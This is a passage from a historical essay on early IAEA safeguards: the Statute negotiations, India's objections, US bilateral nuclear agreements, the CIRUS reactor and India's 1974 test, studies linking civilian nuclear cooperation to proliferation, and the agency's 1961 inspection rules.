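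An inspector who found a breach had to report it to the Director General, who would pass the report to the Board. If the Board agreed that there was a breach, it had to tell the country to correct it at once, and it had to inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country did nothing within a reasonable time, the Board could stop assisting it and ask for the return of what it had received. The agency could also suspend the country from membership. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the country could not delay these measures by starting a legal dispute.

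The penalties were mild. Suspending assistance would have little effect on a government that already had its reactor and fuel, and the agency could not recover material unless that government handed it over. Only the Security Council could take more forceful action, and that was subject to the veto. Baruch had tried to rule out the veto for atomic violations in 1946. The Soviet Union now proposed, and the others accepted, that the agency notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence.

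Article XII begins by giving the agency the listed powers only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement", wording that Fischer credits to India. This keeps inspectors away from a country's other nuclear work and allows each agreement to include only some of the powers. A shipment of a few grams of plutonium to a laboratory, for example, gives little reason to review reactor designs. But a reluctant government could also use the phrase in bargaining, by arguing that almost any power it disliked was irrelevant to its project. Bechhoefer and Stein were not certain what would happen if an agreement contained weaker safeguards than Article XII seemed to require, but they thought there might be a case for enforcing the stronger ones.

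### Bhabha's objections

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, became the main critic of Article XII. In Washington, the Indian delegation had first tried to postpone discussion of safeguards until the agency had opened and was negotiating with individual countries. When that failed, the delegation entered three reservations.

First, India wanted the agency's rights to come from each agreement with a recipient, not from the Statute. Wadsworth saw that this would weaken the agency's bargaining position, because it would start every negotiation with no rights and have to win each one. The Americans kept the list of powers in the Statute, but the phrase about relevance gave India part of what it wanted.

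The second reservation was about natural uranium. India planned to run its CIRUS research reactor on it, and argued that inspecting natural uranium was unfair to countries that had to import it. A country that got its uranium through the agency would have to account for all of it, while a country with its own mines could fuel an identical reactor without inspection. France also opposed safeguards on natural uranium. Fischer attributes this to French resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb.

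Exempting natural uranium would have left inspectors checking a plant's output without knowing its input. A reactor running on natural uranium makes plutonium, and inspectors estimate how much to expect partly from how much uranium has gone in. The conference kept natural uranium subject to accounting. India was right that the result was unequal, but an exemption would have opened one of the two routes to a bomb. Inspecting every country's uranium would have met both concerns, but no major power was prepared to propose it.

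Bhabha also objected to safeguards that followed the material from one generation to the next. If the agency supplied the first load of fuel for a reactor, the plutonium from that fuel might go into a second reactor, which would make more plutonium for a third. Under the Washington draft, inspectors could follow the material through all three. He said that a country that turned to the agency once for help in starting its programme would never be free of inspection. He was right, and the rule was meant to have that effect, because if safeguards covered only the original uranium, a country could run its reactor for a few years, extract the plutonium and use it however it liked.

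India's third reservation, on surplus plutonium, caused the most trouble. The draft let the agency decide how much a country could keep. Bhabha complained that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate countries that had accepted help, since a government planning to use plutonium as fuel would need the Board's permission to keep it. The Americans replied that countries should not stockpile plutonium they had no present use for, because it could quickly be used in weapons.

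The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. A country could keep, under continuing inspection, as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors it already had or was building. It had to deposit the rest with the agency, but could demand it back promptly once it had such a use. The Board could no longer refuse a country its plutonium on economic or political grounds. Bechhoefer and Stein thought this would make little practical difference at first, because hardly any reactor could yet use plutonium as fuel, so most of it would still have to go to the agency. A country could keep much more once it began building reactors that could use it.

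Several other developing countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. Bechhoefer and Stein took the opposing view that three countries with atomic weapons were less dangerous than more than eighty would be. That is a reason to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but it does not show that the arrangement was fair. Under the Statute, a country that asked for help came under inspection, whether or not anyone suspected it of wanting a bomb, while the countries that already had bombs could avoid inspection.

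Safeguards took up about half the debates in New York. Once the delegates had settled the question of plutonium, no obstacle to a unanimous vote remained, and the conference approved the Statute on 23 October 1956.

### An imaginary reactor sale

A hypothetical example makes the articles easier to follow. An agency member has no nuclear plant and wants to buy a power reactor from a foreign manufacturer.

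If the buyer's and supplier's governments arrange the sale without the agency, its inspectors may not enter, even though both countries are members. If the two governments ask the agency to safeguard their agreement, Article III.A.5 allows it to do so, and its inspectors get the Article XII powers relevant to that reactor and its fuel.

The founders expected the buyer to go to the agency instead, under Article XI. The buyer would explain the purpose and extent of the project, and the agency might send experts to look at the plans. These experts would not yet be inspectors, and the buyer would have to approve them. The Board would then consider whether the project was technically feasible, whether the buyer had enough money and trained staff, and whether the plant would be safe. If the Board approved the project, the buyer would sign an agreement promising not to use the help for any military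 purpose and specifying the safeguards that applied.

Article XII applies only after this agreement. The agency can check the reactor's design before construction. Once the fuel arrives, the operator has to keep records of it, and an inspector can come at any time to compare the records with the fuel and question the staff who handle it.

Some years later the buyer reprocesses its used fuel and obtains, say, 100 kg of plutonium. It can use 60 kg in a second reactor it is building, so it may keep that amount, subject to inspection. It has to deposit the other 40 kg (five significant quantities) with the agency. If it refuses, the matter goes from the inspector to the Director General, then to the Board, and then to the Security Council.

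Suppose the buyer also builds a small reactor of its own design, a few kilometres away, and fuels it with uranium from its own mine. The inspector may lawfully enter this reactor only if safeguarded material goes into it, another agreement with safeguards covers it, or the government invites him. A government that wanted a bomb would therefore be foolish to use the plant that the agency was watching.

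### Thailand's amendment

The Statute allows for that invitation because of a Thai proposal. The Washington draft let the agency apply safeguards to its own projects and, when the parties asked, to agreements between governments. In New York the Thai delegation proposed adding that a single state could ask for safeguards on any of its own atomic activities. Fischer says the idea obviously came from the United States.

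Some delegates thought the amendment naive because they could not imagine why any government would submit itself to inspection. The conference accepted it anyway. Later, the committee responsible for making the articles consistent noticed that the Statute had no provision for recovering the cost of such inspections. It was late at night, and the committee decided the situation was too unlikely to need another clause.

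From 1970 the clause became one of the legal bases for inspection under the NPT. Countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and each then asked the agency to apply them. The delegates in 1956 had rightly expected that few governments would volunteer for inspection for its own sake, but they had not foreseen that a separate treaty might give governments a reason to ask. Inspectors later used the same authority in Latin America, under the treaty banning nuclear weapons in the region, and at civilian plants that the nuclear powers offered for inspection.

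Fischer notes that even without Thailand's wording, the older clause on agreements between several governments might have covered the NPT, although its drafters had been thinking of supply contracts. But that clause would not have covered an offer made by one nuclear power acting alone. Without Thailand's wording, the agency might have needed to amend its Statute, which requires the consent of two-thirds of its members.

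### Ratification

Seventy governments signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. Within days Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and the Soviet army was crushing the uprising in Hungary. The US administration now had to persuade the Senate to approve membership of an organisation that it had designed with the Soviet Union.

Bechhoefer, who had worked for the American negotiators and so was hardly neutral, recalled a "venal campaign by a small group" to stop ratification in early 1957. According to him, the government never published Wadsworth's report on the New York conference, which gave other countries full credit for their part in creating the Statute. He suspected that officials feared opponents would use the report against ratification. If he was right, the compromises that had won over the other delegations had become an embarrassment at home.

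Wadsworth defended the agency at Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings in May. The Senate gave its consent on 18 June, on condition that the United States would leave the agency if the members adopted an amendment the Senate had rejected. This made changing the Statute riskier for everyone, so it was fortunate that Thailand's clause was already in it.

The agency could have opened even if the Senate had rejected the Statute. Under the draft that went to New York, the Statute would come into force when 18 countries had ratified it, including any three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. But the United States had promised almost all of the uranium, and without that uranium the agency would have had very little to distribute or inspect.

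The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, by which time 26 countries had ratified it. A commission of 18 governments had meanwhile drawn up the agency's first programme and a 1958 budget of about $3.5 million. The commission recommended that the agency prepare for its safeguards duties and recruit inspectors, although the agency had no projects yet for them to inspect.

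## How bilateral agreements bypassed the agency

Eisenhower had asked governments to give uranium to an international agency. Less than nine months later, and three years before the agency opened, Congress passed a law allowing the United States to supply other countries directly.

Congress rewrote the McMahon Act in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*). American companies could now export reactors, under licence from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to countries that had signed an "agreement for cooperation" with the United States. The AEC could supply nuclear material under the same kind of agreement, and could send natural uranium abroad without one if it decided that this would not harm American interests.

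Congress left room for Eisenhower's pool in Section 124 of the Act, which appears as *International atomic pool* in the U.S. Code (2017) and lets the president make arrangements with a group of nations. But the United States still needs an agreement for cooperation with the group, so a pool had no legal advantage over an agreement with a single friendly government.

Turkey was the first country to sign under the new Act, on 10 June 1955, according to the State Department's *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses* (1955). Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* that the AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kg of uranium-235, out of 100 kg he had approved for research abroad. This was probably the same 100 kg that officials had been advertising since late 1954 as a contribution to the future agency.

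### What a typical agreement contained

The United States signed a similar agreement with Israel on 12 July 1955, the *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955). It covered research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical treatment. The AEC would lease Israel fuel containing up to 6 kg of uranium-235 at any one time, enriched to no more than 20 per cent. It could add a little more to keep the reactor running while used fuel cooled or was in transit. Even if counted as highly enriched uranium, 6 kg is about a quarter of a significant quantity. The two governments would also exchange information on reactor design, safety and the use of radioactive isotopes, but no secret data. American companies could sell equipment directly to Israeli buyers.

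Israel promised not to use anything it received for atomic weapons, weapons research or "any other military purposes", and not to pass it to another country without the AEC's consent. Unless the AEC agreed otherwise, Israel had to return used fuel unaltered, so it could not extract the plutonium. This was stricter than the Statute of 1956, which let a country keep as much plutonium as it could use.

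The inspection terms were much weaker than the Statute's. Israel itself would maintain the safeguards, keep records of the reactor's power and fuel consumption, and report to the AEC once a year. If the AEC asked, Israel had to let American representatives "observe from time to time" the leased fuel and the reactor using it. The agreement gave them no right to approve the reactor's design or question its staff, and no access to any reactor Israel might build with someone else's help.

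The agreement ran for five years and could be renewed. It did not mention the agency, which was still being negotiated. But Fischer reports that under most of the American agreements, the United States would do the inspections itself until the agency eventually took over.

Later in the 1950s the AEC became willing to supply a better fuel for research reactors, highly enriched uranium, with up to 8 kg of uranium-235 per load. It would supply this fuel only to countries whose agreements contained fuller safeguards, and it offered to amend older agreements on those terms.

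### The Soviet terms

By the end of 1958, governments had concluded 68 bilateral agreements for nuclear assistance. Fischer counts 45 by the United States, 12 by Britain, nine by the Soviet Union and two by Canada. The United States had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959 (some countries presumably had more than one of the 45 agreements counted a year earlier). The Soviet Union had agreements with 26 countries by 1968.

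The United States and the Soviet Union both offered research reactors to win friends. Senator John Pastore, a strong supporter of nuclear energy, warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic power to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

A country that took Soviet help had to pledge to use it only for peaceful purposes and to send the used fuel back to the Soviet Union. It did not have to admit inspectors from the Soviet Union or the agency. Taking back the fuel was a safeguard because the plutonium in the fuel went with it, and this was much less trouble than running an inspectorate. But nobody would check whether the recipient had also put some of its own uranium in the reactor and kept the plutonium from that.

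American terms differed from Soviet ones mainly in including a right to observe. If Washington had insisted on the full powers of Article XII, some buyers might have gone to Moscow instead and had no inspection at all.

### No supply, no inspection

As with the bank, Congress wanted to choose the recipients, and buyers found it easier to deal with the manufacturer. The market was also small. The agency's Board of Governors admitted in its 1958–59 report that nuclear power was not yet economically attractive, except in special circumstances. Most countries wanted only a small research reactor, and the United States was already offering to lease them the fuel.

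The agency also could not inspect anything yet. As Fischer put it thirty years later, in 1957 it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The two problems reinforced each other. American officials did not want to send uranium through an agency with no working system of inspection. But the commission that prepared the agency's first programme had not designed one, because nobody could predict what the agency would have to inspect. The commission recommended adapting the procedures to each project, but the agency had hardly any projects.

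According to Fischer, the agency's Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division. In June 1958 India, supported by the Soviet Union and its allies, proposed that the agency not set up the division for the time being. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. A government that wanted a reactor soon had good reason to avoid applying through this Board.

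Sterling Cole, the agency's first Director General, was a former Republican congressman who had chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the United States had insisted on his appointment over Soviet objections. He nevertheless criticised Washington for making so many bilateral agreements that undercut one of the agency's main functions, and he demanded a change of policy. In 1958 he also lost a separate dispute over the US agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which let the Europeans inspect themselves.

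Cole was right that the United States, his own country, was taking the agency's customers. But he was asking it to withhold reactors and fuel until the agency's Board agreed on rules, and the Board did not approve its first general rules until January 1961. He left office later that year, as the United States was starting to discuss handing its inspections over to the agency.

### Japan goes first

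The Statute already let governments ask the agency to safeguard their supply agreements. The supplier, the recipient and the agency would sign an agreement. The supplier would still deliver the reactor and fuel directly, but the agency's inspectors would replace the supplier's.

Japan proposed as early as September 1958 that the agency take over safeguards on its cooperation with the United States. The Americans agreed, "when the Agency is prepared to undertake this service".

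Meanwhile, Japan and Canada gave the agency something to inspect. Canada provided three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, JRR-3, at a token price of one dollar, and the two governments arranged the supply through the agency. Fischer says they wanted to end the deadlock in the Board. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved special safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The Board clearly could not repeat this process for every shipment, so members asked for general rules.

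Once the agency had its first inspection rules in 1961, the United States, Canada and Japan proposed consultations on replacing bilateral inspections with agency ones. On 23 September 1963 the United States, Japan and the agency signed an agreement covering all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan. These included two large reactors, one of them a demonstration power station, and 11 smaller reactors and critical facilities (assemblies for low-power experiments).

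In the same month, Britain and Japan told the agency that they would do likewise. Their agreement would bring in Tokai-1, a British-built power station due to start operating in 1965. The 1961 rules applied only to reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts, and Tokai-1 had an output of 585, so the transfer depended on the Board's decision to extend the rules to larger reactors.

### The reluctant partners

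The United States then decided to require agency safeguards in all new or amended bilateral agreements, except those with Euratom. Britain adopted the same policy. Kennedy administration officials had spent two years debating whether to persuade or force their partners to accept agency safeguards, and had generally preferred persuasion.

Moving inspections from the United States to the agency eventually took some pressure. According to Fischer, every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously. Governments knew the American inspectors and got on well with them, while the agency might send someone from a hostile country. Paul Jolles, the Swiss diplomat who had run the agency's administration in its early years, told Fischer that even Switzerland preferred the Americans, who were usually friendly and easy-going.

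Many agreements were coming up for amendment, and the partners still depended on American fuel and equipment. The early agreements were short, which gave the United States regular opportunities to ask for new terms. Israel's, for example, had been due to expire in July 1960 unless both sides renewed it. In 1965 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered proposed agreements with Israel, Turkey, South Korea, Austria and Brazil, and printed the agency's revised safeguards rules in the same volume.

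In June 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 10 power reactors, 68 research reactors, two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel-cycle plants. These totals include plants that governments had volunteered for inspection and the agency's own projects, so transfers had taken place in fewer than 32 countries, but transfers probably account for much of the growth. Japan had by far the most plants under agency safeguards in 1970, and almost all of the safeguarded plants in continental Europe were American-supplied.

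### Did the agreements cripple the agency?

Fischer thinks the American decision to supply countries directly harmed the agency more than the failure of the bank did. In his view, by the end of Cole's term the agency had not succeeded in any of the three main functions Eisenhower had foreseen for it: supplying material, ensuring peaceful use and promoting nuclear power. He attributes this partly to the United States' actions.

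This argument is convincing for supply, because the United States was offering uranium on easier terms before the agency opened. However, the agency lost little business, since there were few power reactors to fuel.

The argument that bilateral agreements hurt the agency is weaker for inspection. If the United States had supplied countries only through the agency, it would have had to wait until 1961 for rules, and other suppliers would have been free to sell in the meantime. Under the bilateral agreements, dozens of countries promised peaceful use and accepted some outside observation of their plants. When the agency was ready, the United States could transfer existing reactor inspections to it. The United States could also use its control of the fuel to overcome objections, while the agency had no comparable leverage.

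There is less evidence that the agency inherited much inspection practice. Under the Israeli agreement the Americans could only observe, and Jolles's remark suggests that their visits were not very demanding. From 1962 the agency had to test its procedures on plants of different designs, including three research reactors and a power reactor that the United States offered for the purpose.

The agency also inherited inspection rights that varied widely from plant to plant. The Soviet Union had never asked for such rights, so it had none to transfer. Some Western exports also escaped inspection. South Africa sent Israel ten tonnes of uranium oxide in the early 1960s, and the two governments notified the agency, but the only condition was a promise of peaceful use. In India, Canadian safeguards on the CIRUS reactor applied only while it used Canadian fuel, and the reactor later produced plutonium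 for a nuclear explosion. A three-party agreement could not strengthen weak terms unless the recipient agreed to new ones.

The handover was also slow. Japan volunteered in 1958 but did not sign the agreement with the United States and the agency until five years later. The bilateral agreements explain at most part of that delay, because for more than two of those years the agency had no general rules to apply.

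## Whether Atoms for Peace spread the means to make bombs

By January 1961, when the agency approved its first general inspection rules, governments had been sharing reactors, fuel and nuclear knowledge for more than five years. Critics of Atoms for Peace say this sharing made it easier for countries to build bombs. India is the obvious example, because it made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. It is much harder to tell whether India was typical.

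### What countries received

In August 1955 Homi Bhabha chaired a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists presented a great deal of reactor physics and engineering that their governments had kept secret since the war. They also explained how to extract plutonium from used fuel. The operator dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and mixes the solution with an organic solvent, which takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves most of the radioactive waste behind. A further chemical step separates the plutonium from the uranium. A country still had to build a plant where staff could do this by remote control behind thick shielding, but it no longer had to discover the process for itself.

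Foreign scientists and engineers also trained in the suppliers' laboratories. In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argues that civilian help gives a country nuclear expertise and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make its government more willing to start a weapons programme.

Most of the research reactors were too small to make much plutonium. A reactor running on natural uranium produces roughly one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt of heat, so a one-megawatt reactor would have to run continuously for more than 20 years to make a significant quantity (8 kg). A reactor running on highly enriched uranium makes far less, because its fuel contains little uranium-238.

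But highly enriched uranium is itself a bomb material, and four of the largest fuel loads the United States offered in the late 1950s would together have held enough for a bomb. Fuhrmann mentions that in the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it.

### CIRUS and the Indian test

Canada offered India a much larger research reactor in 1955 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme, and the two governments signed an agreement in April 1956. The United States sold India about 20 tonnes of heavy water for the reactor. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS after the countries involved, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960.

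CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat. If it ran for two-thirds of the year, it would make nearly 10 kg of plutonium, slightly more than one significant quantity.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither supplier had an effective way to check. India learned to make fuel rods from its own uranium, so it could avoid Canada's safeguards on the fuel. Bhabha had wanted this kind of freedom when he opposed safeguards on natural uranium during the Statute negotiations.

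India also built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, which began operating in the mid-1960s. It used the type of solvent process that scientists had described in Geneva, and an American engineering firm helped design the plant. India said it needed plutonium to fuel future power reactors, and Bhabha's long-term plans did depend on such reactors.

The suppliers saw the danger before the test. In 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium in an explosive would break its promise about the heavy water. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave Indira Gandhi a similar warning in 1971, but she did not accept his reading of the agreement. The agreement did not define "peaceful", and the United States and the Soviet Union were themselves studying how to use nuclear explosives, which work the same way as bombs, for excavation and mining.

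On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days and ended it in 1976. American officials at first said that no American heavy water had been in the reactor when it made the plutonium, but conceded in 1976 that some probably had.

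India had meanwhile bought two American power reactors for Tarapur, north of Bombay, under an agreement that included safeguards, but it did not use their plutonium for the test. Inspection may have been the reason, but India already had unsafeguarded plutonium from CIRUS, so it did not need to risk diverting any from Tarapur.

### Counting agreements and reactors

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined whether other countries followed India's path, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. He found the same pattern for help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.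 His earlier dissertation had analysed the start of weapons programmes with a Cox regression, which estimates how a condition changes the chance of an event among countries where it has not yet happened.

An agreement is a crude measure of help, since it may lead to a large reactor or to nothing. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four other scholars responded to the article. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found a link between weapons and a much narrower kind of help, the transfer of bomb designs or of enrichment or reprocessing technology.

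In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received the IAEA's technical assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This finding does not apply to most of the agency's work. According to Fischer, its projects in developing countries usually involved radioisotopes and radiation, and relatively few involved nuclear power.

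The main evidence on the other side comes from Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he checked whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. He counted a government as pursuing weapons only if it took an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision to build a bomb. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them, and how often the United States punished them with sanctions.

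| Miller's comparison | With a power reactor operating or under construction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated a weapons programme | 48.1% | 15.2% |
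| Years of weapons pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The top row seems to support Fuhrmann, but the percentages come from only four programme starts in 780 country-years with a reactor and 11 in 5,418 without. When Miller counted only reactors already in operation, the rate was lower with a reactor (0.17 per cent) than without one (0.25 per cent).

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 per cent higher in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, but he could not distinguish the difference from zero. The odds were about seven times as high in countries with a basic industrial capacity as in those without. In seven of his nine models, the estimated effect of nuclear energy was negative, but never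 clearly negative.

Miller's data make it unlikely that power reactors are a common cause of weapons programmes, though there are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued a bomb. Argentina is the only country that had a power reactor running before it began to pursue one, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

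Miller left research reactors out of his count because he was studying nuclear energy. CIRUS was a research reactor, as were most of the reactors countries received in the early years of Atoms for Peace. Miller and Fuhrmann could therefore both be right if small-scale help with research makes a bomb more likely, while a large power programme brings enough outside attention and dependence to cancel that effect.

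### Whether the help came first

Governments that already wanted bombs may have sought nuclear help, which would also explain Fuhrmann's result. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. If a country like that later signs cooperation agreements and starts work on a bomb, the agreements will look like the cause. Counting only agreements signed before the weapons programme began does not fully solve the problem, because a government can want the option of a bomb for years before it takes any step that a researcher would record.

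The suppliers' choices make this worse. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers favoured their allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) reported strong statistical support for his account of suppliers' motives and very little for the idea that they were trying to prevent proliferation. A country with a dangerous neighbour had a reason to want a bomb and might also have been more likely to get help. Fuhrmann finds the strongest link between nuclear help and the pursuit of weapons among threatened countries. The help may have mattered most there, or the threat may explain much of both.

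Selection could also make power reactors look less dangerous in Miller's data than they were. Suppliers might have refused reactors to the riskiest customers, or countries that invested in nuclear energy might have been less interested in weapons for reasons he did not measure. Miller found only one country, Libya, where outsiders had prevented a power reactor, and by then it already had a weapons programme. He concedes that he cannot rule out such effects, because reactors cannot be assigned to countries at random.

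These studies can therefore show which kinds of help tended to go with weapons programmes, but not how many countries would have sought a bomb without Eisenhower's proposal. For India, the documents and the physics are more informative than any regression, because they show that the reactor Canada supplied made the plutonium.

### Would the technology have spread anyway?

Defenders of Atoms for Peace reply that refusing to share would not have stopped other countries from learning, and the early British, Norwegian and Dutch programmes are evidence for this. Miller adds that Iraq, North Korea and Israel all pursued weapons without the cover of a nuclear energy programme. But Israel is a poor example of a country developing nuclear technology without help, because France secretly helped with its reactor and reprocessing plant.

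India, too, would probably have built a bomb eventually without Canada's CIRUS reactor, but the 1974 test would almost certainly have been delayed, perhaps by many years. The first large research reactor that India designed itself, Dhruva, started up in 1985, when Indian engineers already had 25 years of experience with CIRUS.

Hymans (2011) goes further than most defenders and argues that civilian cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" developing countries' capacity to make weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, which considered a bomb but never took major steps towards one. The case is a good reason not to treat every agreement as a gain in capability, though one country cannot show how often cooperation has this effect.

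The defenders' better argument is that supply gave the supplier influence. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that it made more financial sense to run their power reactors on enriched uranium, which they would have to buy from the United States and use under American inspection. The United States kept the price low to encourage that choice. When the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear programme in 1977, most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on how to respond said they had to accept the American demands. They expected nuclear plants to produce half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although they also feared losing American military protection.

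This influence depended on customers needing a steady supply of foreign fuel, but CIRUS ran on Indian uranium. The influence also depended on suppliers being willing to use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other interests took priority.

Suppliers also tightened their rules after the Indian test. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries founded in the 1970s, did the same in 1992. Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear energy and weapons largely to such policies. His results are evidence that controls can work, but not that it was safe to share the technology in 1955, when few controls existed.

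### The agency's double task

The same dispute applies to the agency, because critics see a conflict of interest in its both promoting nuclear technology and inspecting it. Roberts complains in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nobody has settled which of the agency's goals should take priority, and that this sometimes slows the adoption of new inspection tools.

Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history based on the agency's archives, argues that the double task was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy, acceptance and success. The agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation in its first decade, and it took on its far-reaching inspection role only after 1970. This fits the Statute negotiations, where several developing countries compared safeguards to colonial rule. They would have had little reason to join an agency that offered them only inspectors.

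But countries could join without accepting inspection. A long list of members shows that promotion kept governments in the organisation, where they could later agree to more control, but it does not prove that promotion made control acceptable.

The agency might also have won that support with less risk by limiting its help to medicine, agriculture and safety, which could still have been useful to most of its poorer members. Helping a hospital use radioisotopes teaches its staff almost nothing about making plutonium, and if Brown and Kaplow are right, the danger lay in help with the fuel cycle. Such limited help would not have satisfied India, which wanted reactors and its own plutonium and had found a supplier for CIRUS before the agency opened.

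## The first inspection rules, 1959 to 1968

When CIRUS started up in July 1960, the agency still had no general rules for inspecting a reactor. Article XII of the Statute gave it the right to send inspectors, but left open how often they could come, how much warning they had to give and what amount of material was too small to inspect. The Board of Governors had to settle these questions, and several of its members did not want the agency to inspect anything yet.

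Fischer reports that the Board said relatively little about safeguards in its first few meetings. The commission that planned the agency's first programme had asked for only eight professionals in a safeguards division and four in an inspection unit. Even so, Sterling Cole met strong opposition when he tried to fill the first posts in 1958. India moved to put off creating the division, with support from Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies. The Board voted the motion down in June, and in July Cole appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's director and first member.

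The vote gave the agency a safeguards director but changed no one's mind. Soviet delegates compared safeguards to a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. According to Fischer, India and its supporters distrusted any international control over nuclear programmes that had barely begun, and some Western European governments feared for Euratom's separate inspection system.

### Three tonnes of uranium

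Canada had offered three tonnes of natural uranium for JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments arranged the supply through the agency. *Years in Review* (Wedekind, 1997), a chronology of the agency, lists Japan's request as the first it received for nuclear fuel. The arrangement made the supply an agency project, and the Statute required safeguards on every agency project. The Board could no longer avoid the subject of safeguards unless it refused Japan's request.

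The Soviet Union, India, Indonesia and Egypt argued that the proposed safeguards were excessive and unnecessary. The Board approved them anyway in January 1959, as a stopgap until it had general regulations.

The critics had a point about the quantity. Two years later the Board decided that a country with no more than ten tonnes of natural uranium in peaceful use did not need safeguards on it, so three tonnes alone would not have required them. But the long debate over one small reactor gave supporters of standard rules a good example of why such rules were needed.

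### Two years of drafting

The agency's staff gave the Board the first drafts in May 1959. The drafts covered both nuclear safety and diversion, which the Statute treats in the same article, but the Board decided to separate the two. In September it provisionally approved principles on diversion. In January 1960 it asked a committee under Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, to combine and simplify these principles and a longer set of procedures.

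The Board provisionally approved the committee's text on 7 April 1960. A telegram from Vienna to the State Department (1960) reported 16 votes in favour and five abstentions. India, Ceylon, Egypt and the Soviet bloc refused to take part in the vote. The Board then sent the text to the General Conference without making clear whether it wanted approval or only comments. After a heated debate, the Conference voted 43 to 19 to take note of the text and asked the Board to consider the views expressed. The Board gave final approval on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition.

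The result was hard to read. Allan McKnight, whose 1971 study of safeguards Fischer quotes, called it "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". One explanation was that once the Board had agreed on a passage, nobody would suggest even an editorial change for fear of reopening the argument.

### What the 1961 rules covered

The agency published the rules in 1961 as *The Agency's Safeguards*, information circular INFCIRC/26. The rules applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. They included no procedures for reprocessing or enrichment plants, and they exempted mines.

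A reactor came under safeguards if the agency had supplied it or substantially assisted it, or if its government asked for inspection. Safeguards also covered nuclear material that the agency supplied, material used in a safeguarded reactor, and the plutonium that either of these produced. But if a country used that plutonium as fuel to make more, the 1961 rules did not cover the new plutonium. Bhabha had failed to win this limit in the Statute negotiations, and the Board now conceded it for small reactors.

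The rules exempted up to 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium per country from safeguards. A country with between 200 grams and 1 kg had to send one report a year but did not have to accept routine inspections. The rules also exempted reactors below three megawatts, up to a total of six megawatts per country.

The agency calculated these quantities from all the material it knew to be in peaceful use in the country, including material the government had reported voluntarily. This gave governments a reason to report as little as possible, since reporting more could push them over the limit.

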